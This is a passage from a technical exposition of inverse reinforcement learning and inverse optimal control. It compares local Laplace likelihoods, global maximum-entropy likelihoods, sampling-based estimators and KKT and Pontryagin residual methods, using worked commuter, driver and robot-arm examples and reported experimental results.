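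The vector −h is the Newton step to the maximum of the quadratic. The first two terms give the difference between the amount of feature k in the demonstration and the amount the quadratic predicts at its maximum. The last term corrects for the scatter of demonstrations around the maximum under the model. The three terms sum to the observed amount of the feature minus the amount expected under the model.

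The earlier example with demonstrations at 1.4 and 1.6 had the reward −w₁(u − 2)² − w₂u². At w₁ = 40 and w₂ = 10, the peak is at 1.6 and the variance is 0.01.

| | −(u − 2)² | −u² |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the demonstrations | −0.26 | −2.26 |
| Value at the peak | −0.16 | −2.56 |
| Effect of scatter | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Derivative of L, per demonstration | −0.09 | +0.31 |

The demonstrations score lower on the first feature than expected under the model and higher on the second, so the search lowers w₁ and raises w₂. Both differences are zero at the solution, w₁ = 37.5 and w₂ = 12.5. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* derives the same rule for the exact maximum-entropy model, but approximates the expected feature values by expanding around the most probable trajectory instead of the demonstration.

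Levine and Koltun pass these derivatives to L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of its objective from successive gradients. Without D, computing the derivatives also takes time proportional to the length of the demonstration.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, L is a concave function of the weights wherever −H is positive definite, because L is minus the logarithm of an integral of exponentials whose exponents are linear in the weights. The region where −H is positive definite is also convex, so any local maximum in it is the maximum over the whole region. The assumption of local optimality applies to the demonstrator's trajectory and does not add spurious local maxima to the search for the weights.

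### Finding weights to start from

The search must start at weights that make −H positive definite for every demonstration, and such weights can be hard to find. With a grid of Gaussian features, for instance, a demonstration will be near the top of some features and on the outer slopes of others, where the reward curves upward.

For this purpose, Levine and Koltun add a temporary feature with a gradient of zero and a Hessian of −I, where I is the identity matrix. Giving it a weight θᵣ subtracts θᵣ from every diagonal entry of H. They double θᵣ until −H is positive definite for all the demonstrations. For example, if the largest upward curvature is 5, a starting weight of 1 must be doubled three times, to 8.

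The feature amounts to a preference for exactly the actions that the demonstrator took, so the analyst has to remove it before the fit is finished. The likelihood will not remove it. Substituting the feature's derivatives into the gradient formula gives

∂L/∂θᵣ = ½ hᵀh + ½ tr((−H)⁻¹),

which is always positive, so raising θᵣ always improves L. This is the weakness that a narrow bump at the demonstration exploits, in its purest form.

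Setting θᵣ to zero too quickly can leave H singular or nearly so. A penalty of −½μθᵣ² alone would push θᵣ down, but it would reach zero only with an infinitely large μ, since the penalty has almost no slope near zero. Levine and Koltun therefore use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a linear term:

φ(θᵣ) = −½μθᵣ² + λθᵣ.

In each round, the method maximises L + φ and then replaces λ with λ − μθᵣ. If θᵣ has not fallen after a round, the method multiplies μ by ten. Suppose L rises by 3 for each unit of θᵣ, with μ = 1 and λ = 0. The first round ends at θᵣ = 3, where the slope of the penalty balances the slope of L. The update then sets λ to −3, which cancels the slope of L, so the second round ends at θᵣ = 0. In practice the slope of L changes, so the method takes more rounds.

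If no combination of the real features makes −H positive definite for every demonstration, the procedure cannot reach a valid solution at θᵣ = 0. The analyst then has to change the features or leave out a demonstration.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

If the only features are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a robot's hand, every weighted sum is a tilted plane, and none has a peak at a target. Levine and Koltun's Gaussian-process variant can learn such a peak. From the feature values f¹, …, fⁿ stored at points along the demonstrations, and the learned reward values y at those points, it computes the reward anywhere else as

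r(f) = k(f)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where k(f) lists the similarity between f and each stored point, and K contains the similarities between the stored points themselves. Similarity falls off as a Gaussian with distance:

k(f, f′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (fₖ − f′ₖ)²).

The method fits β and the λₖ as well as the values y. A small λₖ makes the reward nearly independent of feature k, while a large one lets it change quickly with that feature. The full method also adds a small noise term to the distance between different points and can include ordinary weighted features alongside the Gaussian process.

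To compute the local likelihood, the program differentiates r(f) by the chain rule to get the slopes and second derivatives, then calculates L as before. It maximises L plus the log probability of the learned values under the Gaussian process, which penalises rewards that differ sharply between similar points. The prior that favours few features is −Σₖ log(λₖ + 1). Levine and Koltun include a second prior term, −½ tr(K⁻²), to avoid degenerate solutions as y shrinks to zero. This term discourages stored points from becoming so similar that one value determines another.

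This flexibility has drawbacks. The objective is no longer concave once the λₖ can vary, so the answer may depend on where the search starts. Far from all the stored points, every similarity is close to zero, and so is the Gaussian-process part of the reward. A planner using that part would treat unfamiliar situations as neutral, even dangerous ones.

### Several agents and automatic differentiation

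Pedestrians and drivers react to each other, but Levine and Koltun's method models only one decision-maker. *Diversity in Action* extends it to two agents, each with its own reward. The agents act simultaneously, so neither knows what the other will do. Each agent's calculation therefore treats the other as a random part of the environment.

The method works backwards, as in the LQR version, and both agents' action probabilities are Gaussian at each step. Each agent's average action depends on the other's, so the method solves a small set of linear equations to find both. It then carries back a separate value function for each agent. With one agent, the formulas reduce to Levine and Koltun's.

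The implementation uses JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program's calculations. The analyst writes only the backward recursion, and JAX differentiates it with respect to the reward parameters. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* notes that common frameworks such as TensorFlow and Torch do not supply efficient second-order dynamic programming, so the analyst still has to write the recursion.

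The team tested the method on 2,000 simulated trajectories in which two agents walk to a goal and an interaction reward pulls them together. It recovered the true parameters of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 to one decimal place, while the original single-agent method, applied to each agent separately, did not. In a test where the agents had different rewards, the single-agent method's estimates were 61 to 78 percent of the true values, depending on the parameter, so their ratios were wrong as well as their overall size. This is probably because the single-agent method assumes each agent knows the other's path in advance. An agent's failure to anticipate the other's random movements would then look like a failure to maximize reward, which lowers the estimated weights.

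The two-agent method assumes that the agents do not coordinate. On data generated by agents that coordinated perfectly, its estimates were about half the true values. Coordinated agents can cancel each other's deviations, so their actions vary more, and under a model without coordination, the extra variation implies weaker preferences.

*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives methods for any number of players, whether they cooperate or compete. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) proves that the action probabilities in linear-quadratic games are Gaussian and extends the backward recursion to many agents.

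Rothkopf and co-workers (2023) keep the local linearisation but model a demonstrator who sees the world imperfectly and moves with some random error. They linearise this model to get an approximate likelihood in a single forward pass. Unlike Levine and Koltun's likelihood, theirs does not require the recordings to include the actions.

*Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) uses automatic differentiation to learn a neural-network cost function for several agents. It differentiates through the calculation of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and maximises the probability of the observed actions. A neural network could also supply the reward in the local likelihood, with automatic differentiation providing g and H. The popular ReLU units would be a problem because the log determinant depends on curvature,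 and a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its inputs, so it adds no curvature of its own. Smooth units such as tanh do add curvature.

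## The case for a global likelihood

When a commuter chooses a toll-free road over a faster motorway with a 4-euro toll, that choice is evidence about how much they value money. The local likelihood cannot use this evidence, because small changes to the drive, such as braking later or steering wider, leave the toll at zero. The toll feature therefore has no slope or curvature at the demonstration, and L is the same whatever penalty the analyst puts on a euro.

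Comparing routes does give the toll penalty. In the table of three routes at the start, the commuter takes the main road 7.39 times as often as the motorway. The natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, and under the maximum-entropy model this must equal four times the toll penalty minus twice the time penalty. The time penalty is 1, so the toll penalty is also 1. Levine and Koltun concede the general point.

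Another argument for a global likelihood is that a planner using the fitted reward will usually search far from the demonstrations for the trajectory with the highest reward. If the fitted weights create a higher peak somewhere the demonstrator avoided, the planner may go there, and the local likelihood does not penalize such weights. In a global likelihood, a high-scoring alternative takes probability away from the demonstration, so maximizing the likelihood favors weights that give the alternative a lower reward.

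### Matching features

Let Fₖ(u) be the total of feature k along the trajectory that the actions u produce. The log likelihood is Σₖ θₖFₖ(u) − log Z, and the derivative of its second part is

∂ log Z / ∂θₖ = (1/Z) ∫ Fₖ(v) exp(r(v)) dv = E[Fₖ].

The last step holds because exp(r(v))/Z is the model's probability of v, so the integral is an average over everything the demonstrator might have done. The exact gradient is therefore

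∂ log P / ∂θₖ = Fₖ(u) − E[Fₖ],

the demonstrated total minus the expected total. The gradient of the local likelihood has the same form, but its expectation comes from the quadratic around the demonstration.

Suppose the commuter takes the main road on 60 percent of mornings and each of the other routes on 20 percent. The average trip then takes 11.8 minutes and costs 0.80 euros. With both penalties at 1, the model predicts 12.06 minutes and 0.36 euros, mainly because it gives the motorway a probability of only 9 percent. The commuter's trips are faster and more expensive than predicted, so the search raises the time penalty and lowers the toll penalty. It stops at 1.10 per minute and 0.82 per euro, where both predicted averages match the observed ones.

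*Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* points out that matching every feature also matches every weighted sum of the features. If the demonstrator's true reward is such a sum, the fitted model earns the same average true reward as the demonstrator, even if the analyst has the weights wrong. The local likelihood does not guarantee this, because its expected totals come from quadratic approximations and not from the behaviour that the weights would produce.

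The second derivative of the exact log likelihood is minus the covariance of the feature totals. The log likelihood is therefore concave for all weights, and the search can start from any of them.

### Soft value iteration

With finitely many states and actions, the analyst can compute Z exactly by working backwards from the last step. Ordinary value iteration gives each state the value of its best action. Soft value iteration replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

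Qₜ(x, u) = r(x′, u) + Vₜ₊₁(x′),  Vₜ(x) = log Σᵤ exp Qₜ(x, u).

Here x′ is the state reached by taking action u in state x, and V is zero after the last step. At the starting state, V equals log Z. The probability of each action is exp(Q − V), and applying these probabilities step by step from the starting state gives the expected feature totals.

Suppose the motorway branches off at the commuter's first junction, and the main road and the side streets split at the second. The soft value at the second junction is log(e⁻¹² + e⁻¹³) = −11.687, slightly higher than the best route's −12 because there are two reasonable ways to continue. At the first junction it is log(e^(−11.687) + e⁻¹⁴) = −11.592, which is the logarithm of the 9.24 millionths found by adding up the routes directly. The probability of not taking the motorway is exp(−11.687 + 11.592), or about 0.91, which equals the combined probability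 of the other two routes.

For continuous problems, the only error comes from the grid, but halving the grid spacing for the four-joint arm multiplies the number of states by 256.

### Sampling with a learned controller

Sampling avoids the grid. If the analyst draws M trajectories v₁, …, v_M from a distribution q that can produce any trajectory, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(vⱼ)) / q(vⱼ).

This is importance sampling, and dividing by q corrects for trajectories that q produces too often. The estimate is most accurate when q is proportional to exp(r), but the analyst cannot sample from that distribution without already having solved the problem.

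*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) repeatedly runs the current controller on the robot, updates the reward using all the trajectories collected so far, and adjusts the controller to score higher on the new reward while keeping its behaviour varied. It limits the size of each adjustment so that the controller doesn't change too much in response to a poor early estimate of the reward. Because the trajectories come from the robot itself, the method needs no model of the dynamics. The reward can be a neural network.

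Some earlier methods left out the division by q. Finn and colleagues show that this makes the estimate inconsistent, and that it failed to recover the right distribution in a test with a known answer. They also had to add demonstrations to small batches of samples, because otherwise the objective often became unbounded. In the commuter example, this happens if the demonstrations include the motorway but the samples never do. The expected toll is then always zero, and the fit can lower the toll penalty without limit.

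The team tested the method on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot placed a dish in a rack on every trial and successfully poured almonds into a cup on 85 percent of trials. Relative entropy IRL, which samples from a fixed distribution, succeeded on none of the dish trials and 10 percent of the pouring trials.

These figures are for the controllers trained alongside the reward. When the team trained new controllers on the finished reward, they still succeeded every time on the dish task, but their success rate on pouring fell to 34 percent. The team attributes the drop to the sampling distribution, which had made the learned reward local. They address this by keeping the controller and discarding the reward, which doesn't help an analyst who wants the reward itself.

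Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still describe Z as the main computational challenge. They want to update the reward after each new observation, but the logarithm of a sum over samples makes this difficult. They therefore minimise a simpler loss that compares demonstrations with samples term by term. They prove that this loss is an upper bound on the guided cost learning objective when costs and sampling densities are bounded.

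### Langevin sampling

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, draw trajectories without training a controller. They start from an arbitrary action sequence and repeatedly move it uphill while adding noise:

u ← u + ½δ² ∂r/∂u + δz.

Here δ is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The slope ∂r/∂u comes from a backward recursion like the one for g, applied to the current trajectory instead of the demonstration. After enough small steps, the sequence is approximately a random draw from the maximum-entropy model. The analyst then estimates the gradient by subtracting the sequence's feature totals from the demonstration's, without computing Z. One draw per demonstration is enough for each update because the errors average out over many updates.

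In their driving tests, Xu and colleagues take 64 steps per draw to balance accuracy against computing time. Each run starts with all controls at zero, so the car initially drives straight. They chose sampling because they doubt that the Laplace approximation is accurate for complex costs. A second version of the method trains a neural network to propose better starting trajectories, which can shorten the runs and help them reach the right peaks.

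### Expanding around the best trajectory

The Laplace approximation can also serve a global likelihood if the analyst applies it at the top of the highest peak. Let u* be the trajectory with the greatest total reward. The gradient there is zero, so the expansion is

r(v) ≈ r(u*) + ½ (v − u*)ᵀ H(u*) (v − u*).

Integrating the exponential of this gives

Z ≈ exp(r(u*)) · (2π)^(d/2) / √|−H(u*)|,

and the log likelihood of the demonstration becomes

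log P(u | x₀) ≈ r(u) − r(u*) + ½ log|−H(u*)| − (d/2) log 2π.

The term ½ gᵀH⁻¹g in the local likelihood estimates how much reward the demonstrator missed nearby. The global likelihood replaces this term with r(u) − r(u*), which measures all the reward the demonstrator missed, including any from taking a different route. The two formulas agree exactly when total reward is quadratic.

The new formula also works where the reward curves upward, which leaves the local likelihood undefined. A demonstration 1.5 units from the top of the hill exp(−u²/2) lies in such a region, and the expansion around the top uses its true reward shortfall of 0.675. At a well-defined peak, −H is positive definite, so the search can start without a temporary feature.

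A global likelihood also gives some protection against narrow features. The earlier example of the driver who turned at u = 0.5 shows this if we leave out the second street and add a bump 0.01 units wide centred on that spot. The table gives the probability density of the demonstration for two weights on the bump.

| Weight on the bump | Expanding around the demonstration | Expanding around the best trajectory | Exact |
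|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25.2 | 0.722 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 1.29 |

With a weight of 0.4, the bump's peak is still lower than the hill's, so the expansion around the best trajectory leaves out the bump and is nearly exact. With a weight of 1, the bump becomes the highest point, and both approximations have the same error.

However, the analyst has to solve the forward problem again for every set of weights. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* recommends differential dynamic programming, which repeatedly solves a linear-quadratic problem around the current trajectory and also produces the curvature. The formula includes only one peak, so if a second peak is equally high and wide, Z is twice the formula's value. When a change in the weights makes a different peak the highest, the curvature term can jump.

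### Keeping only the best trajectory

A cruder approximation drops the curvature as well:

log P(u | x₀) ≈ r(u) − r(u*).

The same chapter calls this "rough and ready" and suggests it for spotting unusual demonstrations, since it requires only a planner, but it is riskier for learning. The gradient is now Fₖ(u) − Fₖ(u*), and a demonstrator who makes mistakes tends to do worse than the best trajectory on every feature. Each update then shrinks the weights without making the best trajectory any worse, so the weights keep shrinking until the reward vanishes.

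Suppose the commuter takes the side streets on one morning in four and the main road on the others, for an average travel time of 12.25 minutes. If both penalties start at 1, the best trajectory is the 12-minute main road, and it remains the best as the time penalty shrinks. The derivative with respect to the time penalty therefore stays at −0.25, and the penalty falls to zero, as it did when the analyst assumed exact optimality. Under the full model, a smaller time penalty makes the side streets more likely, so the expected time rises. With the toll penalty held at 1, the expected time reaches 12.25 minutes at a time penalty of about 0.64, and the search stops there.

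Xu and colleagues treat replacing each sample with an optimised trajectory as a convenient modification of their sampling method. When the modified method converges, the optimised trajectories match the demonstrations' average features. They argue that this suits an engineer who wants good control and does not want to model how much the demonstrations vary.

### How a global method becomes local

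All of these approximations depend on finding the alternatives that matter. For any distribution q over trajectories,

E_q[r] + entropy(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ P),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ P) measures how far q is from the maximum-entropy model P, and is zero only when they are the same. Training a controller for reward plus entropy therefore pushes the left-hand side up towards log Z. But suppose the controller matches P perfectly within one basin and never leaves it. The left-hand side then equals the logarithm of that basin's own integral, and the analyst is fitting a likelihood that leaves out every other basin.

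The analyst may not be able to tell from the output that a peak has been missed, because the samples look consistent and the gradient settles to zero. In the example of the driver choosing between two streets, a thousand draws from a Gaussian fitted to the first peak would usually all miss the second, even though the second holds 88 percent of the probability. Langevin sampling has a similar weakness, because a run has to cross the region of low probability between peaks by chance. Xu and colleagues warn that even long runs easily get stuck at one peak, though they are discussing a different use of Langevin sampling, training a trajectory generator.

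A trajectory optimiser causes the same problem more directly. If the analyst starts it at the demonstration, it finds only the best trajectory nearby. The resulting likelihood is close to the local one but takes more work to compute. The analyst can check for this by running the sampler or optimiser from several very different starting points and seeing whether the estimate of log Z changes.

Newer methods still depend on a good solution to the forward problem. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) train a policy for the current reward and derive an efficient formula for how that policy would change if the reward changed. The formula is exact only if the policy can represent the maximum-entropy distribution and training has fully succeeded, which is not the case when the policy is stuck in one basin.

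### Using a solver to supply the alternatives

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, replace Z with a short sum. It contains exp(r) for the demonstration and for trajectories that a solver produces during the fit. Their method, MO-IRL, starts with small equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the forward problem with the current weights and add the resulting trajectory to the sum.
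2. Look for a change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable compared with the other trajectories in the sum.
3. Solve again with the new weights, and accept the change if the result is closer to the demonstration in its features or its total reward. Otherwise, try a quarter of the change, up to ten times.

Early reward weights are poor, and the mistakes they lead to are informative. In a simulated robot-arm task, the arm first went straight to the target through the obstacles. Comparing that path with the demonstration gives evidence for an obstacle penalty. The local likelihood would miss this evidence if the demonstration stayed far enough from every obstacle, because the penalty is zero beyond a set distance.

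The tests compared MO-IRL with two earlier methods, IS-IRL and PI²-IRL, on a point moving in a plane and a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm with 37 cost features. For each task, a solver produced one demonstration from known weights. IS-IRL and PI²-IRL both begin with 20 noisy variations of that demonstration. The table shows the true cost of the trajectory that each method's weights produce, divided by the cost of the trajectory from the true weights.

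| Task | MO-IRL | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, one obstacle | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3.58 |
| Point, four obstacles | 1.19 | 11.8* | 12.5* |
| Point, five obstacles | 1.13 | 1.16 | 12.3* |
| Arm, original task | 1.14 | 1.18 | 42.4* |
| Arm, obstacles and target moved | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.08* |

\* Did not reach the target.

For the arm, MO-IRL used 14 trajectories and took 22 seconds. IS-IRL used 55 and took 51 seconds, and PI²-IRL used 20 and took 100 seconds. Mehrdad and colleagues caution that computing times depend on the implementation. The last row is hard to interpret because, in the new layout, the trajectory from the true weights hits the obstacles, while the one from MO-IRL avoids them but has twice the cost.

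MO-IRL kept only the latest solver trajectory in all these tests, so its sum had two terms, one for the demonstration and one for that trajectory. Two terms are enough to tell which way the weights should move, but not to approximate an integral over all trajectories. Once the demonstration scores higher than the single alternative, multiplying all the weights by ten makes the demonstration even more probable. The size of the weights then depends on the limits and penalties the analyst sets rather than on how much the demonstrator varies. This does little harm when a solver produces flawless demonstrations, but it would matter for recordings of people.

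MO-IRL also depends heavily on its safeguards. In the four-obstacle task, it failed completely without its acceptance test, its penalty on large weights and the shortened copies of each trajectory that it adds to the comparison. The solver is a local optimiser and also produced the demonstrations, so the tests do not show that MO-IRL would find a better route in a distant basin.

### How quickly the estimates improve

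If the analyst can compute Z exactly, theory shows how much data the global likelihood needs. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of bounded features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, and most of them concerned how well the learned behaviour performs. The 1/n result is for a min-max form of maximum-entropy IRL, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the dynamics are deterministic.

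They measure the error relative to the covariance of the feature totals, so an error in a weight counts for less if the weight's feature hardly varies between plausible trajectories. On this scale, with K features and a demonstrator who follows the model, the average squared error is about K/n for large n, regardless of the number of time steps. They also prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate in this setting by more than logarithmic factors.

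For the commuter whose true penalties are both 1, the covariance gives standard errors of 0.24 for the time penalty and 0.16 for the toll penalty after 100 mornings, and half those values after 400. The toll penalty is the easier of the two to estimate, even though the local likelihood gives no information about it.

More data does not correct a wrong assumption about the demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their bounds still hold when no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but the estimates then approach the model's best-fitting weights. If the commuter has never heard of the motorway, its absence from the record counts as a refusal to pay the toll under the global likelihood. The fitted toll penalty then rises to the highest value the analyst allows, however many mornings are on record.

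## The case for optimality conditions without a likelihood

At a local optimum, the gradient of total reward is zero. An analyst who believes a demonstration is locally optimal can therefore look for weights that bring the gradient at the demonstration as close to zero as possible, without specifying how probable any other trajectory was.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is

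g = Gθ,

where column k of G is the gradient of feature k at the demonstration. The analyst minimises the squared length of g, called the residual:

‖Gθ‖² = θᵀ(GᵀG)θ.

Setting every weight to zero would make the residual zero, so the analyst excludes this answer with a normalisation, such as requiring the weights to sum to one.

The problem is small, since for the robot arm with 400 torques and, say, ten features, GᵀG is only a 10-by-10 matrix. The residual is convex in the weights, so with a linear normalisation any local minimum is global. Because the method never uses the Hessian, it also works where the local likelihood L is undefined. For the same reason, it needs no temporary feature to start the search and can use a penalty like −w|u − c|.

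The earlier example had demonstrations at 1.4 and 1.6 and the reward −w₁(u − 2)² − w₂u². If the weights sum to one, the negated gradients at the two demonstrations are 2.8 − 4w₁ and 3.2 − 4w₁, and the sum of their squares is smallest at w₁ = 0.75. This gives the same three-to-one ratio of weights as the local likelihood. The local likelihood also gave an estimate of 50 for the sum of the weights, based on the scatter of the demonstrations. The residual method cannot estimate that sum, because the normalisation fixes it in advance.

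### The choice of normalisation

The ratio of the weights can also depend on the normalisation. The table repeats the calculation under four rules, for the original demonstrations and for a more scattered pair with the same mean.

| Normalisation | w₁/w₂ from 1.4 and 1.6 | w₁/w₂ from 1.0 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ = 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| w₂ = 1 | 2.85 | 1.00 |
| w₁ = 1 | 3.05 | 5.00 |
| w₁² + w₂² = 1 | 3.03 | 4.24 |

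The size of the gradient is the distance to the peak multiplied by the curvature, which here is 2(w₁ + w₂). The fit can therefore shrink the residual either by moving the peak closer to the demonstrations or by reducing the curvature. Fixing the sum of the weights fixes the curvature, so the fit can only move the peak. If w₂ is fixed at 1 instead, lowering w₁ reduces the curvature, so the estimate of w₁ is too low. More demonstrations with the same mean and scatter would not change any of these estimates. The local likelihood does not need normalised weights here because its curvature term penalises low curvature.

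If the demonstrations satisfy the conditions exactly, and only one combination of the columns of G gives zero (up to scale), any normalisation that allows the true weights only sets their scale. The choice of normalisation starts to matter when the demonstrations are imperfect, and researchers have not settled on one rule. Qu, He and Duan (2024), in *3DIOC*, study linear systems with quadratic costs and choose the weight matrices with the smallest ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) leaves the weights free and puts a lower bound on another unknown in the optimality conditions.

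### Limits on the actions

This approach handles limits better than the local likelihood. For the driver who holds the accelerator to the floor, the local likelihood could wrongly suggest that the driver was balancing speed against fuel. With total reward −w₁(u − 3)² − w₂u², the gradient at u = 1 is 4w₁ − 2w₂.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the standard first-order conditions for an optimum with constraints. They allow a non-zero gradient if it pushes against a limit. With the limits written as cⱼ(u) ≤ 0, the conditions are

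g = Σⱼ λⱼ∇cⱼ,  λⱼ ≥ 0,  λⱼcⱼ(u) = 0.

The multiplier λⱼ measures how fast the reward would increase if limit j were relaxed, and it must be zero if the demonstrator has not reached that limit. For the driver, the multiplier can offset any positive gradient, so every w₂ from zero to 2w₁ fits perfectly. The analyst can learn from this demonstration only that the fuel penalty is at most twice the weight on speed.

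Inverse KKT methods minimise ‖Gθ − Σⱼ λⱼ∇cⱼ‖² over the weights and multipliers together. Both enter linearly, so the problem is convex. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) also uses the multipliers to discover unknown limits. It treats the edges of the recorded data as candidate limits and keeps the ones with large multipliers. In a simulated pendulum with a motor limited to 5 newton-metres, the multiplier for that limit was positive when the recording included the period of full torque and zero when the recording started later.

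They then studied three people, each of whom moved one end of a jointed wooden object 15 times after a robot had disturbed the other end. The team predicted each movement using a model fitted to the same person's other 14. Including limits on the joints reduced the average prediction error from 0.96 to 0.78 degrees for the first person, from 3.26 to 2.45 for the second and from 1.87 to 1.56 for the third. Nobody knows these people's true weights, so the experiment tests only the predictions.

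A recording may also stop before the task is over, so the last actions may serve purposes it does not show. Menner and colleagues therefore require every alternative trajectory to end in the last recorded state, and this constraint's multiplier takes the place of the reward still to come. In their pendulum simulation, about half a second of data was then enough to recover the true weights. Without the constraint, an inverse KKT method and a likelihood method similar to Levine and Koltun's both failed, even with long recordings. Since both failed, the cause was the missing end condition, not the choice between a residual and a likelihood.

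### Continuous time

In continuous time, the corresponding conditions come from Pontryagin's principle. Suppose the state changes at the rate ẋ = F(x, u) and the reward per unit of time is θᵀf(x, u). The Hamiltonian combines the two:

𝓗 = θᵀf(x, u) + pᵀF(x, u).

The costate p(t) is the value of a small change in the state at time t, like the quantity z in the backward recursion for the gradient. An optimal trajectory without limits on the actions satisfies

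ṗ = −∂𝓗/∂x,  ∂𝓗/∂u = 0.

Suppose a demonstrator controls the velocity u of a cart, so ẋ = u, and the reward is −θ₁x² − θ₂u². The first condition gives ṗ = 2θ₁x and the second gives p = 2θ₂u. Together they give θ₂u̇ = θ₁x, so the cart's acceleration divided by its position equals θ₁/θ₂. If the recorded position is e^(−2t), the acceleration is 4e^(−2t), so θ₁ is four times θ₂.

A real recording will not satisfy both conditions exactly. In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013) choose θ and p(t) to minimise the total squared violation of both conditions over time. The violations are linear in both unknowns, so this is a linear-quadratic control problem in which p is part of the state and ṗ is the control. A single backward pass leaves a quadratic function of θ and the initial costate, which the analyst minimises under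 a normalisation. Johnson and colleagues suggest fixing one weight at 1 if prior knowledge allows it.

They compared the method with three earlier ones that solve the forward problem repeatedly. In each of 50 trials per system, every method received one perfectly recorded optimal trajectory.

| System | Residual method: time | Residual method: weight error | Earlier methods: time | Earlier methods: weight error |
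|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, quadratic cost | 4 s | 0.00000006 | 68–280 s | 0.07–0.70 |
| Unicycle | 2 s | 0.00003 | 63–448 s | 0.03–0.52 |
| Elastic rod | 1 s | 0.00004 | 9–95 s | 0.03–0.97 |

These are ideal conditions for a residual method, because the true weights make the residual exactly zero. Johnson and colleagues left noisy recordings for later work. The earlier methods were also designed to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour or feature totals, and they were much better at this than at recovering the weights.

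### How the residual weighs different errors

The residual ‖g‖² and the unclaimed reward −½gᵀH⁻¹g both measure how far a demonstration is from optimal, but the residual gives more weight to errors in directions of high curvature. In a direction with curvature k, a miss of distance s produces a gradient of size ks, which adds k²s² to the residual and ½ks² to the unclaimed reward.

An invented driver chooses a steering adjustment u₁ and a speed adjustment u₂. Haste favours (1, 1) and comfort favours (0, 0), and steering matters three times as much as speed to both:

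r = −θ₁[3(u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)²] − θ₂[3u₁² + u₂²].

If the weights sum to one, the peak is at (θ₁, θ₁), and the second derivatives are −6 for steering and −2 for speed. The driver chooses (0.2, 1), so the steering suggests a low weight on haste and the speed suggests a high one. The table gives the best compromise under each of three measures.

| θ₁ | Squared residual | Unclaimed reward | Squared distance to the peak |
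|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 2.88 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 6.40 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The residual is smallest at 0.28, close to the value implied by the steering, because a steering error counts nine times as much as a speed error of the same size. For the unclaimed reward, the factor is three and the residual is smallest at 0.40. The local likelihood gives the same proportions because the curvature here depends only on the sum of the weights.

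The residual also depends on the units of the actions. Recording steering in degrees instead of radians makes the reward's gradient with respect to steering about 57 times smaller, and steering's contribution to the residual about 3,300 times smaller. The unclaimed reward stays the same because the Hessian also rescales, which cancels the change in the gradient.

The measure in the last column of the table treats equal errors in the two actions equally. Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, derive this measure by assuming that the demonstrator's plan is optimal and that Gaussian noise then disturbs the actions. For a quadratic reward and equal noise in every action, the most likely reward weights minimise ‖H⁻¹g‖², the squared length of the Newton step. Their method therefore uses a probability model, though a different one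 from the maximum-entropy model.

### What noise does to the estimates

*Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) explains why noise biases the residual method. Minimising ‖Gθ‖² is a regression in which the outcome is always zero and the noise is in G. The estimates therefore stay biased however many demonstrations the analyst collects, whereas noise in the outcome, as in an ordinary regression, would average out.

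One of their remedies is to find a single action sequence that satisfies the conditions exactly and lies as close as possible to all the demonstrations. For the demonstrations at 1.0 and 2.0, this is u = 1.5, where the gradient is w₁ − 3w₂. Setting this gradient to zero gives w₁ = 3w₂ under every normalisation in the earlier table. However, the unknown actions multiply the unknown weights, so the problem is no longer convex.

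Noise also makes limits harder to handle. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) points out that a noisy recording has zero probability of lying exactly on a limit. If the recording of the driver's accelerator reads 0.98 instead of 1, the KKT conditions force the multiplier to zero, which brings back the false conclusion about fuel. Menner and Zeilinger instead compare combinations of active limits by likelihood. To save time, they discard any limit that, even in the best case, could not make the data more likely than a fit with no active limits.

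They tested this approach on a linear and a nonlinear simulated system, each with four equally weighted features and one action limited to between −1 and 1. They combined 13 levels of noise in the actions with 13 levels in the starting state and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. Without noise, all the methods reproduced the optimal actions exactly. As the noise grew, the residual method's error rose faster than that of either likelihood method. On the linear system, the residual method took a median of 0.15 seconds. The likelihood method that treated the recorded starting state as exact took 1.2 seconds, and the one that also estimated the starting state took 3.1 seconds. The simulated noise had exactly the form that the likelihood methods assume, which gave them an advantage.

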